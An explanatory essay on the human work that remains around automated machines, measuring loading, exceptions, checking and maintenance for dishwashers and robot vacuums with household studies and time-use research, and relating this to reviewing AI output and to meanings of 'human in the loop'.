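# Why people still work alongside automated machines: dishwashers, robot vacuums, self-checkout and what they suggest about AI

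## What work is left when a machine takes over a task

Automation, the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, seldom covers a whole task. A dishwasher washes plates, but somebody has to load and unload it. A robot vacuum sweeps the floor, but its owner has to clean the robot. At a self-checkout, the shopper scans the goods while an attendant watches. People who use an AI system to write a report or a piece of software generally read through the result. Psychologists and engineers have studied this leftover work since at least the early 1980s, at first in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Economists began studying it later, through research on jobs and wages. How much work remains, who does it and whether it is shrinking vary a good deal between machines.

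### One dishwasher cycle

The manual for one Bosch household dishwasher details the work left to the owner. Before the cycle, the owner scrapes large food scraps off the dishes and sets aside anything that cannot go in: wooden utensils, copper and tin, antique pottery, plastic that is not heat-resistant, and anything soiled with wax or paint. Pans and other very dirty items go in the lower rack, where the spray is stronger. Bowls and cups go in with their openings down, knives with their points down, and curved pieces at an angle so water runs off. Nothing may block the spray arms or the lid of the detergent dispenser. The owner then puts detergent into the dispenser, which must be dry, shuts the lid, picks a programme, presses start and closes the door.

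The owner has nothing to do while the dishwasher runs, unless a fault stops it or somebody wants to add another dirty dish. Afterwards, the owner opens the door slightly, lets the dishes cool for a few minutes and unloads from the bottom rack up, so that water from above does not drip onto the dishes below. Bosch also asks owners to check the tub and filters after each cycle.

Other chores are less frequent. The owner tops up the salt or rinse aid when a light on the panel shows that it is running low. The owner also washes the filters under the tap, takes off the spray arms to clear the nozzles, and wipes the door seals. On models without a reminder, Bosch recommends running an empty cleaning programme every two months. Bosch's *Dishwasher Quick Start Guide* (2024) recommends cleaning the filters every two months, while *How to clean a dishwasher*, from the British consumer organisation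 Which?, recommends once a month. Samsung, by contrast, tells owners of its machines that "all you need to do is to run the cycle". Its instructions go from scraping and loading to shutting the door, and leave out the unloading.

### Four kinds of residual labour

Residual labour is the human work that a task still needs after a machine has taken over its main step. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves that person "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Bainbridge named two such tasks, monitoring the automatic system (checking) and taking over when it goes wrong (exceptions). A dishwasher adds two more kinds of residual labour: loading, because it handles physical objects, and maintenance, because it gets dirty.

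Loading means putting the input into the form and place that the machine needs, and taking the output away. It includes scraping, sorting, measuring out detergent and unloading. Factories divide work the same way. Byrne (2017), in *Ask Art*, a column on manufacturing by a retired chief executive, describes production lines called *chaku-chaku*, Japanese for "load-load". A worker carries each part through a series of simple machines, loading it into each one for a single operation. Byrne calls this loading and moving "the tricky and expensive part of full automation".

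An exception is a case the machine cannot complete, so a person has to step in. A Bosch dishwasher displays a code for many of its exceptions. One code means the water supply valve is closed, and another means the filters are blocked. The owner opens the valve or cleans the filters, then restarts the dishwasher.

Checking means inspecting the machine's output for errors that the machine has not reported. If a badly placed pan stops a dishwasher's lower spray arm from turning, the plates may come out with food on them, and Bosch's troubleshooting list gives no code for that. An error that nobody notices unless someone checks is a hidden failure. This one is mild, since the person who unloads will probably see the food. Bainbridge was worried about worse cases, in which an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and so masks it until the process can no longer be controlled.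 She argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also doubted that people could make up for hidden failures by watching more closely, because experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Maintenance is the cleaning, refilling and repair of the machine. It is needed every so often rather than with every use. It overlaps a little with exceptions, since a blocked filter can be either a monthly chore or the reason a wash has stopped. Less maintenance also tends to mean more exceptions. An owner who never cleans the filters saves some minutes, but then spends them dealing with error codes and dirty plates.

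### Jobs, tasks and steps

A job consists of tasks, each with several steps. Washing up, for instance, involves clearing the table, scraping, washing, rinsing and drying the dishes, and putting them away. A dishwasher does the washing, rinsing and drying, leaving the other steps to a person.

Economists owe this view of work largely to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which treats work as a series of tasks and argues that computers replace people in "routine" tasks, those a machine can do by following explicit rules. The paper points out that cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did but could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) adds that new tasks also appear that people do better than machines, which creates new demand for labour.

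These models mostly treat tasks as independent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at the order of the steps, which is what matters for the work left to people. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person verifies the result, and automated if the AI's output goes to the next step unchecked. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI did the middle three steps in one go, the data scientist would verify only the drafted report. The fetching and analysis would then be automated, the drafting augmented, and the first and last steps manual. A dishwasher works in much the same way, since nobody inspects the plates between the wash and the rinse.

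Their model also gives a simple rule for how much time a person spends when the AI is unreliable. If each attempt takes the person *t* minutes to prompt and verify, and succeeds with probability *q*, the expected human time is *t*/*q*. This holds if attempts fail independently and the person recognises a failure on seeing it. In one of their numerical examples, a step takes six minutes by hand. Prompting and verifying take only 3.5 minutes, but the AI succeeds three times in ten. The expected time with the AI is therefore 3.5/0.3, or about 11.7 minutes, so that step, taken alone, is quicker to do by hand.

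### Counting the minutes

The four kinds of residual labour add up to a figure that allows comparison between very different machines:

human minutes per use = *L* + *pE* + *cK* + *M*/*n*

- *L* is the time for loading and unloading, in minutes.
- *p* is the chance of an exception, and *E* the minutes it takes to resolve one.
- *c* is the share of outputs that somebody checks, and *K* the minutes per check.
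- *M* is the maintenance time in a given period, and *n* the number of uses in that period.

A hypothetical household spends 9 minutes loading and unloading the dishwasher for each wash. One wash in twenty goes wrong and takes an extra 10 minutes. Nobody checks the dishes as a separate chore. Maintenance takes 20 minutes a month, spread over 25 washes. The household therefore spends 9 + 0.05 × 10 + 0 + 20/25 = 10.3 minutes per wash.

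Loading takes nearly all of that time. Eliminating failures would reduce the household's time to 9.8 minutes, while halving the loading would reduce it to 5.8. With the same monthly maintenance but only five washes, the figure rises to 13.5 minutes. The machine saves labour only if these totals are lower than the time needed to wash the same dishes by hand.

The formula leaves out the machine's running time and the consequences of errors that get through. A zero for checking may mean that the output needs no check, that someone checks it in passing (as when putting a plate away), or that nobody is looking and failures go unnoticed. Standing by also counts as checking, so an attendant who watches a machine for a whole shift adds the whole shift to the checking time, even if nothing goes wrong.

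Research on AI uses a similar sum. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues compared AI models with human professionals on work tasks. They added the time a model takes to produce a draft, the time an expert takes to review it, and the time a person needs to put it right multiplied by the chance that it isn't good enough. The sum leaves out the time spent writing the request, which is the equivalent of loading the machine. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an analysis of how to measure the time that AI saves, works through their figures for OpenAI's GPT-5. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, and graders preferred the model's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks from scratch, the human time comes to 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 355 minutes, a saving of 12%.

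Much of that result depends on *E*, and redoing everything is the pessimistic assumption. If repairs took no time, the same figures would make the expert about three and a half times as fast. Models newer than GPT-5 (2025) fail less often, which shrinks the exception term but leaves the checking term unchanged. *Counting the Bandages* points out that unless review gets quicker, an expert who spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft can work at most 404/109, or about 3.7, times as fast as before, however good the model is. Even this limit assumes that the review catches every error.

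### Whether the work has gone, and who does it now

When a machine saves one person time, somebody else can end up doing the work, so it helps to ask separately whether the work is gone, whether it has passed to another person, and whether that person is paid. A dishwasher eliminates the scrubbing of most plates. At a self-checkout, the scanning still happens, but an unpaid shopper does it instead of a paid cashier. This is shifted labour, meaning work that has moved from a paid employee to an unpaid customer or household member. A shop that counts only the minutes on its payroll will record all the scanning as a saving, so the formula has to include the time of everyone who works on the task.

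Nardi and Ekbia (2017) argue in *Automation and Heteromation* that the public debate about robots and jobs overlooks this kind of work. They use "heteromation" to mean labour that people do in support of computer systems and businesses for little or no money. Their examples include scanning one's own groceries, writing online reviews and doing small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they put earnings at about $2 an hour. Their earlier paper, *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, describes a sequence in which one generation of technology pushed people out of the process and the next drew them back in as users who perform critical tasks.

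Heteromation is a wider idea than shifted labour. It also includes online reviews, for example, which are largely new work that employees didn't do before. Work that changes hands can also be paid. *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) describes the people who label data, moderate content and check facts for AI systems. They are paid, though badly, and the customers of those systems rarely see them.

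### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

A process has a human in the loop if it cannot finish, or is not allowed to finish, without a person's action. The Bosch dishwasher has both limits, starting with the fact that it cannot load itself. It can start on a signal from the owner's phone, but under one setting somebody must first press a button on the machine, and opening the door cancels that permission. Another setting lets the phone start it at any time, though the machine's abilities are the same under both. Another rule, which nobody can switch off, pauses the machine unless the door closes within four seconds of someone pressing start. This helps prevent a child from starting it by accident.

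*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises a consequential act; and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the model. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that people now use the phrase mainly to make AI systems sound safe, without examining what the human oversight consists of.

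*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output appears, the person is a "gate" and is properly in the loop. If the process carries on by default and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a "switch", usually described as "on the loop". A car might need the driver's confirmation for each lane change but choose its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is then a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. When the car brakes in an emergency, it acts too fast for the driver to be either.

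Their test does not show why the person is there. A compulsory signature is a gate even when the machine has already done all the work, and Baum and Laux note that somebody who clicks "approve" every time without exercising judgment provides no oversight. Bainbridge gave two reasons, apart from technical limits, for expecting people to stay. Automating a step may cost more than it is worth, a possibility economists have since modelled, or the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with no human in it. The reason affects how long the person stays. A better machine can replace someone who was only there to finish its work, but someone whom a law, an insurer or a nervous public has put there as a safeguard may remain long after the machine can do the whole task alone.

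## The dishwasher: washing is automated, loading and unloading are not

### Washing without hands

A dishwasher's pump forces hot water and detergent through holes in rotating arms, and the jets hit whatever surface faces them, clean or dirty. A person at a sink instead holds each plate, looks for the food on it and rubs it off.

Inventors spent decades on other methods before pressurised water jets succeeded. In the first American design, from 1850, the user poured hot water into a tub and turned a crank to throw it over the dishes. *Washer woman* (Works in Progress, 2025), a history of the dishwasher, describes a similar tub from 1863. Its inventors must have doubted that splashing was enough, because they added a compartment where the user could hold one dish at a time against revolving sponges. Another design held a plate between two brushes that turned in opposite directions. The first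 machine to succeed commercially was Josephine Cochrane's, which used water jets. Her first patent, in 1886, covered separate systems for soapy water and rinsing water. By 1903 her machine drew hot water from a pipe and could run off a motor, so the user no longer had to pour or crank.

A dishwasher's jets are gentler than a scouring pad, so it relies on heat, strong detergent and time. A normal cycle takes about two hours, and some economy programmes on machines in the European Union run for up to seven and a half. The slow wash is little inconvenience because the owner doesn't have to be there.

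This way of washing also explains the chores that remain. The owner has to scrape the plates because the machine recirculates the same few litres of water, so a lump of rice travels with the water until the filter catches it or it lodges in a nozzle. The jets travel in straight lines, so a bowl that leans on another shields it. A cup standing upright fills with dirty water. Racks therefore hold the dishes apart and at a slant. In a cupboard, plates need to be stacked close together by size, so somebody has to take apart the dirty pile, spread it over the racks, and stack it again once it is dry.

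A dishwasher's jets can clean a plate, a ladle or a lunch box without the machine having to tell them apart. Loading is harder to mechanise because the dishes start out jumbled together. Whoever does it has to pull a greasy fork from under a bowl, notice the paper napkin stuck to it, and find a free slot of the right shape. Cochrane's method removed the need for hands and eyes during washing, but not during loading or unloading.

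A household with two dishwashers can avoid most of the unloading by taking clean dishes from one machine as needed and putting dirty ones in the other. The machines switch roles once the dirty dishes have been washed. This requires a second machine and space for it. There is no equally simple way to avoid loading, short of a robot with hands.

### Minutes at the sink and at the rack

In the best-known tests of washing up by hand, researchers at the University of Bonn, led by Rainer Stamminger, had 113 people from seven European countries each wash 12 place settings in a laboratory. On average, each person used 103 litres of water and 2.5 kWh of energy and took 79 minutes, according to the study's summary as quoted in *The science of dishwashers vs handwashing*, a guide by the retailer Appliances Online. An efficient dishwasher uses about 15 litres and 1 kWh per load, according to Wendy Ruopp,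 an editor at *EatingWell* magazine.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. In *Manual dishwashing habits* (2010), Berkholz, Stamminger and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 150 people in the UK. A later comparison covered 289 people from nine countries, who all washed a standard number of plates with a standard amount of dirt. Their water use ranged from 18 to 473 litres per session.

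To work out how much labour a dishwasher saves, somebody also has to time the loading. Porras, Keoleian and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to household manual and machine dishwashing*, did this as part of a University of Michigan study of the environmental burden of washing up. Forty employees of the appliance maker Whirlpool loaded a dishwasher as they would at home, then washed a load by hand in their usual way. The load was eight place settings of plates, cups, bowls, platters, glasses and cutlery, with a standard amount of dirt. Three more employees learned a recommended method, soaking and scrubbing the dishes in a basin of hot water and rinsing them in a basin of cold. After dropping a few outliers, the researchers had these averages:

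| What the person or machine did | People or test runs | Minutes | Water (litres) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washed by hand under a running tap | 16 | 44.7 | 86 | 3.02 |
| Washed by hand with a basin and a tap | 15 | 33.2 | 48 | 2.46 |
| Washed by hand in a basin | 6 | 38.7 | 26 | 1.22 |
| Washed by hand using the recommended method | 3 | 44.3 | 36 | 0.68 |
| Loaded the machine after rinsing or soaking | 28 | 13.8 | 13 | 0.53 |
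| Loaded the machine with no pretreatment | 9 | 8.8 | – | – |
| Machine ran a normal cycle (steel model) | 3 | 118 | 13 | 1.56 |

Washing by hand in the usual ways took an average of 39 minutes, weighted by the number of people in each group. Loading the dishwasher took 25 minutes less with a pre-rinse and 30 minutes less without one. The machine then ran for 118 minutes without anyone's help. Both methods got the dishes clean enough, with average scores between 83 and 95 on an index where the American standard is 70.

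Water and energy use depend more on how people behave. Rinsing everything first doubles the water used for a machine load to about 26 litres, as much as people washing by hand in a basin used for the whole job. The recommended hand-washing method needed less than half the energy of the machine cycle. Porras and colleagues estimated greenhouse gas emissions over ten years, including manufacture and disposal, at 5,620 kg for typical hand washing, 2,090 kg for typical machine use and 1,610 kg for recommended hand washing. But the recommended method took 44 minutes a load, and two of the three people who tried it said they would not keep it up.

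The study has some weaknesses as a measurement of labour. Whirlpool part-funded it and its staff helped run the laboratory work, and people who work for a dishwasher manufacturer may load one faster than others. Only nine people loaded without any pretreatment. A real kitchen also has frying pans and wooden spoons, which often end up in the sink however good the machine is. Observing people at home would capture more of this. *Usage of dishwashers* reports on a project that did so in 200 households in Germany, Italy, Sweden and the UK in 2007 and 2008. The households kept diaries and photographed their loaded machines for two weeks, and in 82 homes a webcam recorded what happened at the sink.

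### Work that the machine does not need

About three quarters of the people in the Michigan study rinsed or soaked the dishes before loading them. They took five minutes longer to load than those who did not, and those five minutes made up more than a third of their loading time. Participants chose whether to rinse or soak, so slower people may have been more likely to do it. Even so, rinsing eight place settings must take a few minutes.

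Owners' manuals advise against rinsing, and the machines in the study reached acceptable scores without it. But the people who rinsed may have had reasons to. The standard test lets food dry for two hours, while a household that runs the machine every other day leaves it much longer. Some owners may also have learned to distrust an older machine. If they rinse every load to guard against a hidden failure, they never find out that a new machine would have cleaned the dishes anyway, so the habit can outlast the fault that caused it.

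### The formula with measured minutes

These measurements can go into the formula for human minutes per use, *L* + *pE* + *cK* + *M*/*n*. Porras and colleagues did not time people putting dishes away, but five minutes is a reasonable guess for eight place settings. It applies to both methods, since most people in the study air-dried their hand-washed dishes and would have had to put those away too.

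For a household that does not rinse, *L* is 8.8 + 5 = 13.8 minutes. With the same failures and monthly maintenance as in the earlier hypothetical household, and the 215 loads a year that the US Department of Energy assumes, exceptions add 0.5 minutes and maintenance adds 1.1 minutes. If nobody checks the dishes separately, the total is 15.4 minutes, compared with 44 minutes by hand. A household that rinses spends 20.4 minutes. The dishwasher removes between half and two thirds of the work.

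In the household that does not rinse, loading and unloading are again most of the remaining work, at 90%. Dishwashers now use less water and electricity, but these improvements save the owner hardly any time.

A dishwasher also makes financial sense mainly because it saves time. Porras and colleagues estimate that over ten years, including the price of the machine, the steel model costs $2,600, a cheaper plastic one $1,770 and washing by hand $1,560. If an hour of the owner's time is worth $23.40, the average American hourly income at the time, either machine pays for itself within a year. That value is high for someone who would otherwise spend the half hour watching television, but people do seem to care about the time. Two thirds of those in the study said saving time was their main reason for owning a dishwasher. Research Outreach, summarising a review that Stamminger co-wrote, reports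 that most participants worried about how long washing up takes rather than about the resources it uses.

### Whether housework shrank

Saving 25 minutes a load, four times a week, comes to about 1.7 hours. A household may still spend that time on another chore, and researchers have argued for half a century over whether appliances as a whole reduced housework at all.

The sociologist Joann Vanek began the argument in 1974 with *Time Spent in Housework*, an article in *Scientific American*. She compared time diaries that American homemakers had kept for the Department of Agriculture between 1924 and 1932 with surveys from the 1960s. Women with paid jobs did less housework than their mothers and grandmothers had, but women without paid jobs spent just as long on it, even though they had many more appliances.

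The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in her book *More Work for Mother* (1983), and later in the *Invention & Technology* article "Less Work For Mother?", that machines removed the drudgery of housework but not the hours, which stayed at 50 to 60 a week for a full-time housewife. One reason was that standards rose. Families with a washing machine changed their sheets and underwear more often, and by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964.

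Another reason was that households lost paid help. The number of American household servants fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920 while the number of households grew, so the rate fell from about 91 servants per thousand households to 58. In better-off homes, the wife now vacuumed where a maid had once swept. Electric washing machines also displaced laundresses and commercial laundries. Cowan counts the car as a household appliance because once families had cars, grocers and doctors could stop coming to the house. This shifted labour on a large scale from paid delivery workers to unpaid drivers.

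Cowan's explanations suit dishes less well than laundry. A family with a dishwasher may take a clean glass for every drink, but it is unlikely to dirty ten times as many plates. The timing doesn't fit either, because servants disappeared from most homes long before dishwashers arrived. According to Works in Progress, only about 7% of American homes had a dishwasher in 1960, so Vanek's comparison ends before dishwashers could have had much effect on the national average.

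Later researchers have also disputed the flat trend itself. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) went back to the original diaries, many of which had survived in the US National Archives, whereas Vanek had worked from published tables. Together with more recent diaries, they show that women's time on cooking and cleaning kept falling, while their time on childcare and shopping rose and offset part of the gain. Much of the disagreement with Cowan is therefore about what counts as housework, since she included driving a child to hockey practice.

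To find out why the time had shifted, Gershuny and Harms traced more than 93% of the diary keepers in the census, which gave them details of each woman's household. They could then separate out the change that came from smaller families or more paid work. Most of the change remained even among women in similar circumstances, and they attribute this remainder partly to labour-saving technology. The method cannot isolate the effect of a particular machine, because the remainder would also include the effects of anything else that changed behaviour, such as ready-made food.

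A more direct test is to compare homes that have an appliance with homes that do not. Michael Bittman, James Mahmud Rice and Judy Wajcman did this in *Appliances and their impact* (2004), using a 1997 Australian survey that recorded how people spent their time and which appliances they owned. They found that appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work and were sometimes associated with more of it. Jonathan Gershuny replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that they had mistaken a difference between people for a change over time. A family with three children that cooks often is more likely to buy a dishwasher than a single person who eats out, and it would have more washing up whether or not it bought one. This is a strong objection, and to settle the matter researchers would need to follow the same households before and after they bought the machine, or find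 some that got one by chance. The Australian result still counts against the claim that buying appliances is enough to keep a household's hours of housework low.

The division of housework between men and women has changed more clearly than the total time spent on it. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimated hours for the whole population by linking old diary studies of particular groups to modern surveys. She found that prime-age women's weekly hours of home production fell by about six between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 by 2005. Men's rose by 13 over the century, and the average per person rose slightly. Women did 6.8 times as much housework as men in 1965 but only 1.7 times as much in 2012, according to The Society Pages' *Interpreting changing household patterns* (2015). When a husband starts loading the dishwasher, part of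 the time his wife saves comes from work moving to him rather than to the machine.

By a rough estimate, dishwashers could explain about one hour of the 11-hour fall in weekly housework between 1965 and 2010. According to Works in Progress, a typical married couple did 39 hours of housework a week in 1965 and 28 in 2010. Over the same years, the share of families with a dishwasher rose from 14% to 70%. If each new owner saved 1.7 hours a week, the average saving across all families would be 0.56 × 1.7, or about one hour. Even this is probably too high, since around a fifth of American owners use their machine less than once a week. An effect that small would be easy to miss in national surveys. That may be why, as Daminger observes in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, researchers have proved and disproved Vanek's claim many times.

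American women still spent an average of 55 minutes a day preparing food and cleaning up in 2025, and men 31 minutes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities*. These figures combine cooking with cleanup, so they don't measure time spent on dishes alone. The bureau's *46 percent of men did food preparation or cleanup on average day* reports that the share of men who do any of this work on a given day rose from 35% in 2003 to 46% in 2017, while the share of women rose from 66% to 69%.

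### Restaurants and the limits of volume

If households load dishwashers by hand only because they have too few dishes to justify automating the job, restaurants should no longer need people to do it. Restaurants and hotels were the first to adopt the dishwasher. Cochrane had meant her machine for housewives, but it cost $350 in 1911, about $12,000 in today's money, and few homes had electricity or piped hot water. Businesses with many dishes to wash could afford it. The largest of her early models could wash and dry 240 dishes in about two minutes.

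At that speed, loading becomes the bottleneck. A worker who needs two seconds to place each dish takes eight minutes to load 240, so it would take four people to keep such a machine busy, not counting anyone scraping plates or putting them away. Higher volume spreads the machine's price and maintenance over more dishes, so *M*/*n* shrinks almost to zero. It reduces *L* much less, because someone has to handle each extra dish too.

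Large kitchens now use conveyor machines. A worker scrapes and sprays the dishes and sets them in a rack, and a belt carries the rack through washing and rinsing zones to a colleague at the far end. In the biggest machines, the plates stand directly on pegs on the belt. Workers no longer wait between loads or open and shut doors, and each can repeat one movement quickly. But a worker must still position the dishes at one end, and the machine delivers them only as far as a table at the other, so loading has become a full-time job. The United States still has several hundred thousand people paid to wash dishes, nearly all of whom work with a machine.

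Restaurants have had more success with unloading. Many leave their glasses in the racks they were washed in and stack the racks until the bar needs them. The racks are used for both washing and storage, like the machines in the household with two dishwashers. This suits glasses because they are uniform and a bar uses them by the dozen.

Dishcraft, a Californian start-up, tried to extend this kind of redesign to loading. It made plates and bowls with metal in the base so that its robot could hold them with magnets and did not have to work out how to grip unfamiliar dishes. The robot washed the dishes one at a time and inspected each with a camera. Dishcraft later moved the washing from its customers' kitchens to a central site, so that one installation could serve many workplace canteens. It collected their dirty dishes and delivered clean ones.

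This removed the need for a person to set each plate in a rack, but it worked only for Dishcraft's own dishes, and pots and pans stayed in the kitchen. Somebody also had to put the dirty plates into the company's carts, and in a canteen that can be the diner, who is not paid for it. Washing the dishes centrally also meant that people had to push carts and drive a van. The company has since closed, but that is weak evidence about whether the robot was good enough, because the company depended on office canteens, which emptied during the Covid-19 pandemic. The approach would be harder for a household to copy, since it would have to replace most of its crockery and still carry the plates from the table.

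## The robot vacuum: preparing the floor, rescuing the robot and cleaning it

Dishcraft redesigned plates so that its robot could pick them up, and owners of robot vacuums have changed their homes so that the robot could get around without help. They have propped lamps on books, cut the tassels off rugs and, in one case, bought a new refrigerator. A robot vacuum drives to the dirt, so nobody has to load it like a dishwasher, but someone still has to clear the floor beforehand and take the dust away afterwards.

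### How the robot covers a floor

A robot vacuum is a low, usually round machine with motorised wheels, a rotating brush, a fan and a small dust bin. The best known is the Roomba, which the American company iRobot introduced in 2002. Early Roombas drove in spirals, followed walls and changed direction when they bumped into something. They had no map of the home, but given enough time they covered most of the floor.

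Many current robots make a map first. A laser scanner or camera detects walls, furniture or features of the ceiling, and software uses these to draw the map and track the robot's position on it. The robot then cleans in parallel strips, room by room. Other sensors detect nearby obstacles and the drop at the top of a staircase. When the robot has covered the map, or its battery runs low, it returns to its dock to recharge.

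In *Lessons learned from robotic vacuum cleaners entering the home ecosystem* (2014), Vaussard, Fink and colleagues tested seven robots in a mock two-room flat of 15.5 square metres. Three had no map, three mapped with a camera and one with a laser. Even the slowest mapping robot was about three times as fast as the robots without maps, which could not tell when they had finished. But the robots without maps covered the floor reliably, while two of the camera robots missed a gap between the sofa and a wall in half their runs.

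The researchers also scattered 15 grams of flour, sand and wood shavings on several surfaces. Most of the robots picked up about 90% of it from smooth concrete, compared with over 98% for an ordinary Dyson vacuum. On short-pile carpet none picked up as much as 35%, and none could clean long-pile carpet at all. Newer robots have much stronger suction, so these figures are a poor guide to what a 2026 model picks up.

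### The owner's new chores

The detailed field studies also date from the robot's early years, when Roombas had no map, could not recognise objects and had to be emptied by hand. Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo published an early one in 2006, an ethnographic study of American households. The households they studied cleaned more often, both at planned times and when somebody noticed dirt, and people moved obstacles out of the robot's way.

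For *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 enthusiasts found through an online Roomba forum. These owners watched the robot, rescued it from under chairs and let it out of the bathroom. Most also spent about 15 minutes cleaning its brushes, bin and motors nearly every time they used it, because dust on the sensors could make it circle in place. Cleaning the robot was the only new chore they complained about, though they all preferred it to vacuuming. The researchers had chosen people who wrote fondly about their robots, so other owners may have tolerated less.

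For *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010), Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave Roombas to 30 Atlanta households that had never owned a robotic appliance, and made 149 visits over six months. Before the robot arrived, every household expected to use it throughout the home. By the end, many ran it in one room at a time, choosing a different room each time. They had also found ways to remember its upkeep, such as leaving its cleaning tool beside the house keys. In three homes, children aged 9 to 12 had become the main users and also emptied the bin and changed the filters.

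Owners sometimes took over parts of the job that the robot could do alone. In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) followed nine households in Switzerland for six months in 2011, using five rounds of visits and cleaning diaries. About a third of the robot's recorded runs lasted 15 minutes or less, because people tended to stop it by hand before it finished. Vaussard and colleagues report that most of the same nine households unplugged the charging dock between runs to save electricity. This disabled scheduled cleaning, so somebody had to start each run. Six households were also afraid to let the robot clean while they were out, and staying home to watch it adds to the time spent checking on it.

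*Housewives or Technophiles?*, a survey of 379 Roomba owners by Sung, Grinter and colleagues, found that nearly two thirds still did some vacuuming by hand. They did it to reach corners, edges and stairs, to pick up pet hair, and to clear up small messes at once. The Swiss households kept the robot out of the bathroom because they feared a wet floor would damage it. The bathroom accounted for 35% of their hand vacuuming but 2% of the robot's runs.

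### Rearranging the home

Owners call changing a home to suit the robot "roombarization". Of the 30 forum enthusiasts, 27 had done it, compared with 48% of the broader group in the survey. A few people started making changes before they had seen the robot run.

Some of these changes only have to be made once. In Atlanta, one household put a book under a lamp so that the robot would not get stuck climbing the lamp's base, and another cut the tassels off a rug. One of the enthusiasts replaced a refrigerator with one that the robot could clean beneath. A family in the Swiss study bought covers for the cables behind the television. The time these changes take soon becomes negligible when spread over every later run.

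Owners had to repeat other changes before each run, such as folding up rugs, picking up toys and moving cables. This work is a form of loading, like scraping plates before a wash. Throughout the same six-month study, one man who lived alone put his coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs away each time he used the robot.

Some households benefited from the tidying itself. A 71-year-old woman in the Swiss study had kept stacks of magazines on her living room floor for more than two years. She felt sorry for the robot, which kept bumping into them, so she moved them and was glad to have the space back. Some parents hoped that the robot would get their children to pick up their toys, and one of the forum enthusiasts reported that it had. If a household wanted a tidy floor anyway, it makes little sense to count all the tidying as work created by the robot.

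Living with other people made rearranging harder. Fink and colleagues noticed that someone living alone could put a troublesome carpet away, while a family had to agree first.

### Households that stopped using it

Fink and colleagues report that three of the nine Swiss households made the robot part of their routine, four used it now and then, and two gave it up. Vaussard and colleagues write that six of the nine stopped using it "after a while", probably because they counted the four occasional users as having stopped. The two groups were not clearly separate. Fink and colleagues class the woman with the magazines as an occasional user, but also report that she stopped completely after about three months.

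Of the two households that gave up on the robot, one had vacuumed almost every day and the other hardly ever. The most devoted user, the man who moved his coffee table, went from vacuuming once a month or less to running the robot daily. Expectations may have mattered more than cleaning habits. Before seeing the robot, people who later rejected it rated it 5.7 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 among those who later adopted it, but the groups were so small that this is only suggestive.

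The Atlanta study gives clearer reasons why two households stopped using their robots. One man had said beforehand that he would rather not have a robot if he had to clear the floor for it, and he stopped after a few runs for that reason. Another household liked how well the robot cleaned but gave up after five months of frequent breakdowns.

These studies may understate how many buyers give up. Fink and colleagues recruited only people interested in having a robot. The survey respondents were owners, and Sung and colleagues say researchers still need to hear from people who have abandoned theirs. On the other hand, Fink and colleagues and the Atlanta researchers supplied the robots free, and someone who has paid several hundred dollars may try harder to make one work.

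### Docks, cameras and an arm

Manufacturers have since tried to remove many of these chores. Kasiya (2026), in *4 Robot Vacuum Brands That Users Recommend You Steer Clear Of*, lists laser mapping, AI obstacle avoidance and self-cleaning stations among the features of mid-range and premium models. Each feature removes some human work but adds a little of another kind.

With a map, the owner no longer has to carry the robot from room to room or close doors to keep it in one place, but does have to set up the map, name the rooms and mark any areas to avoid. The map can also go out of date. BGR's *10 Common Mistakes Robot Vacuum Owners Should Try To Avoid* warns that a robot may lose its way after somebody rearranges the furniture, and may leave through an open front door.

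A self-emptying dock uses a fan to suck dust from the robot's bin into a larger bag or container. The owner no longer empties the bin after a run, but has to change the bag every month or two, buy new ones and occasionally clear a blockage. Owners who emptied the bin by hand also saw the brush each time. With a dock, hair can wind around the brush for weeks before anybody notices.

A mop-washing dock rinses the robot's mop pads, and many models dry them too, so the owner doesn't have to wash a dirty cloth after each run. But the owner does have to fill a tank with clean water, pour away the dirty water and scrub the tray where the pads are washed. Each run uses about the same amount of water, so the tanks need attention every few runs. A dock connected to the water supply and a drain removes the need to fill and empty tanks by hand, but somebody has to install the pipes.

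Camera-based obstacle avoidance uses image recognition to detect things such as cables, socks and pet mess, so the owner can leave more on the floor and has to rescue the robot less often. But the robot goes around a sock and leaves the dirt under it. An older robot that jammed on the sock would have stopped, and the owner would have known. The newer one finishes its run and returns to the dock, so the owner won't know it missed a patch without checking the floor or the map in the app.

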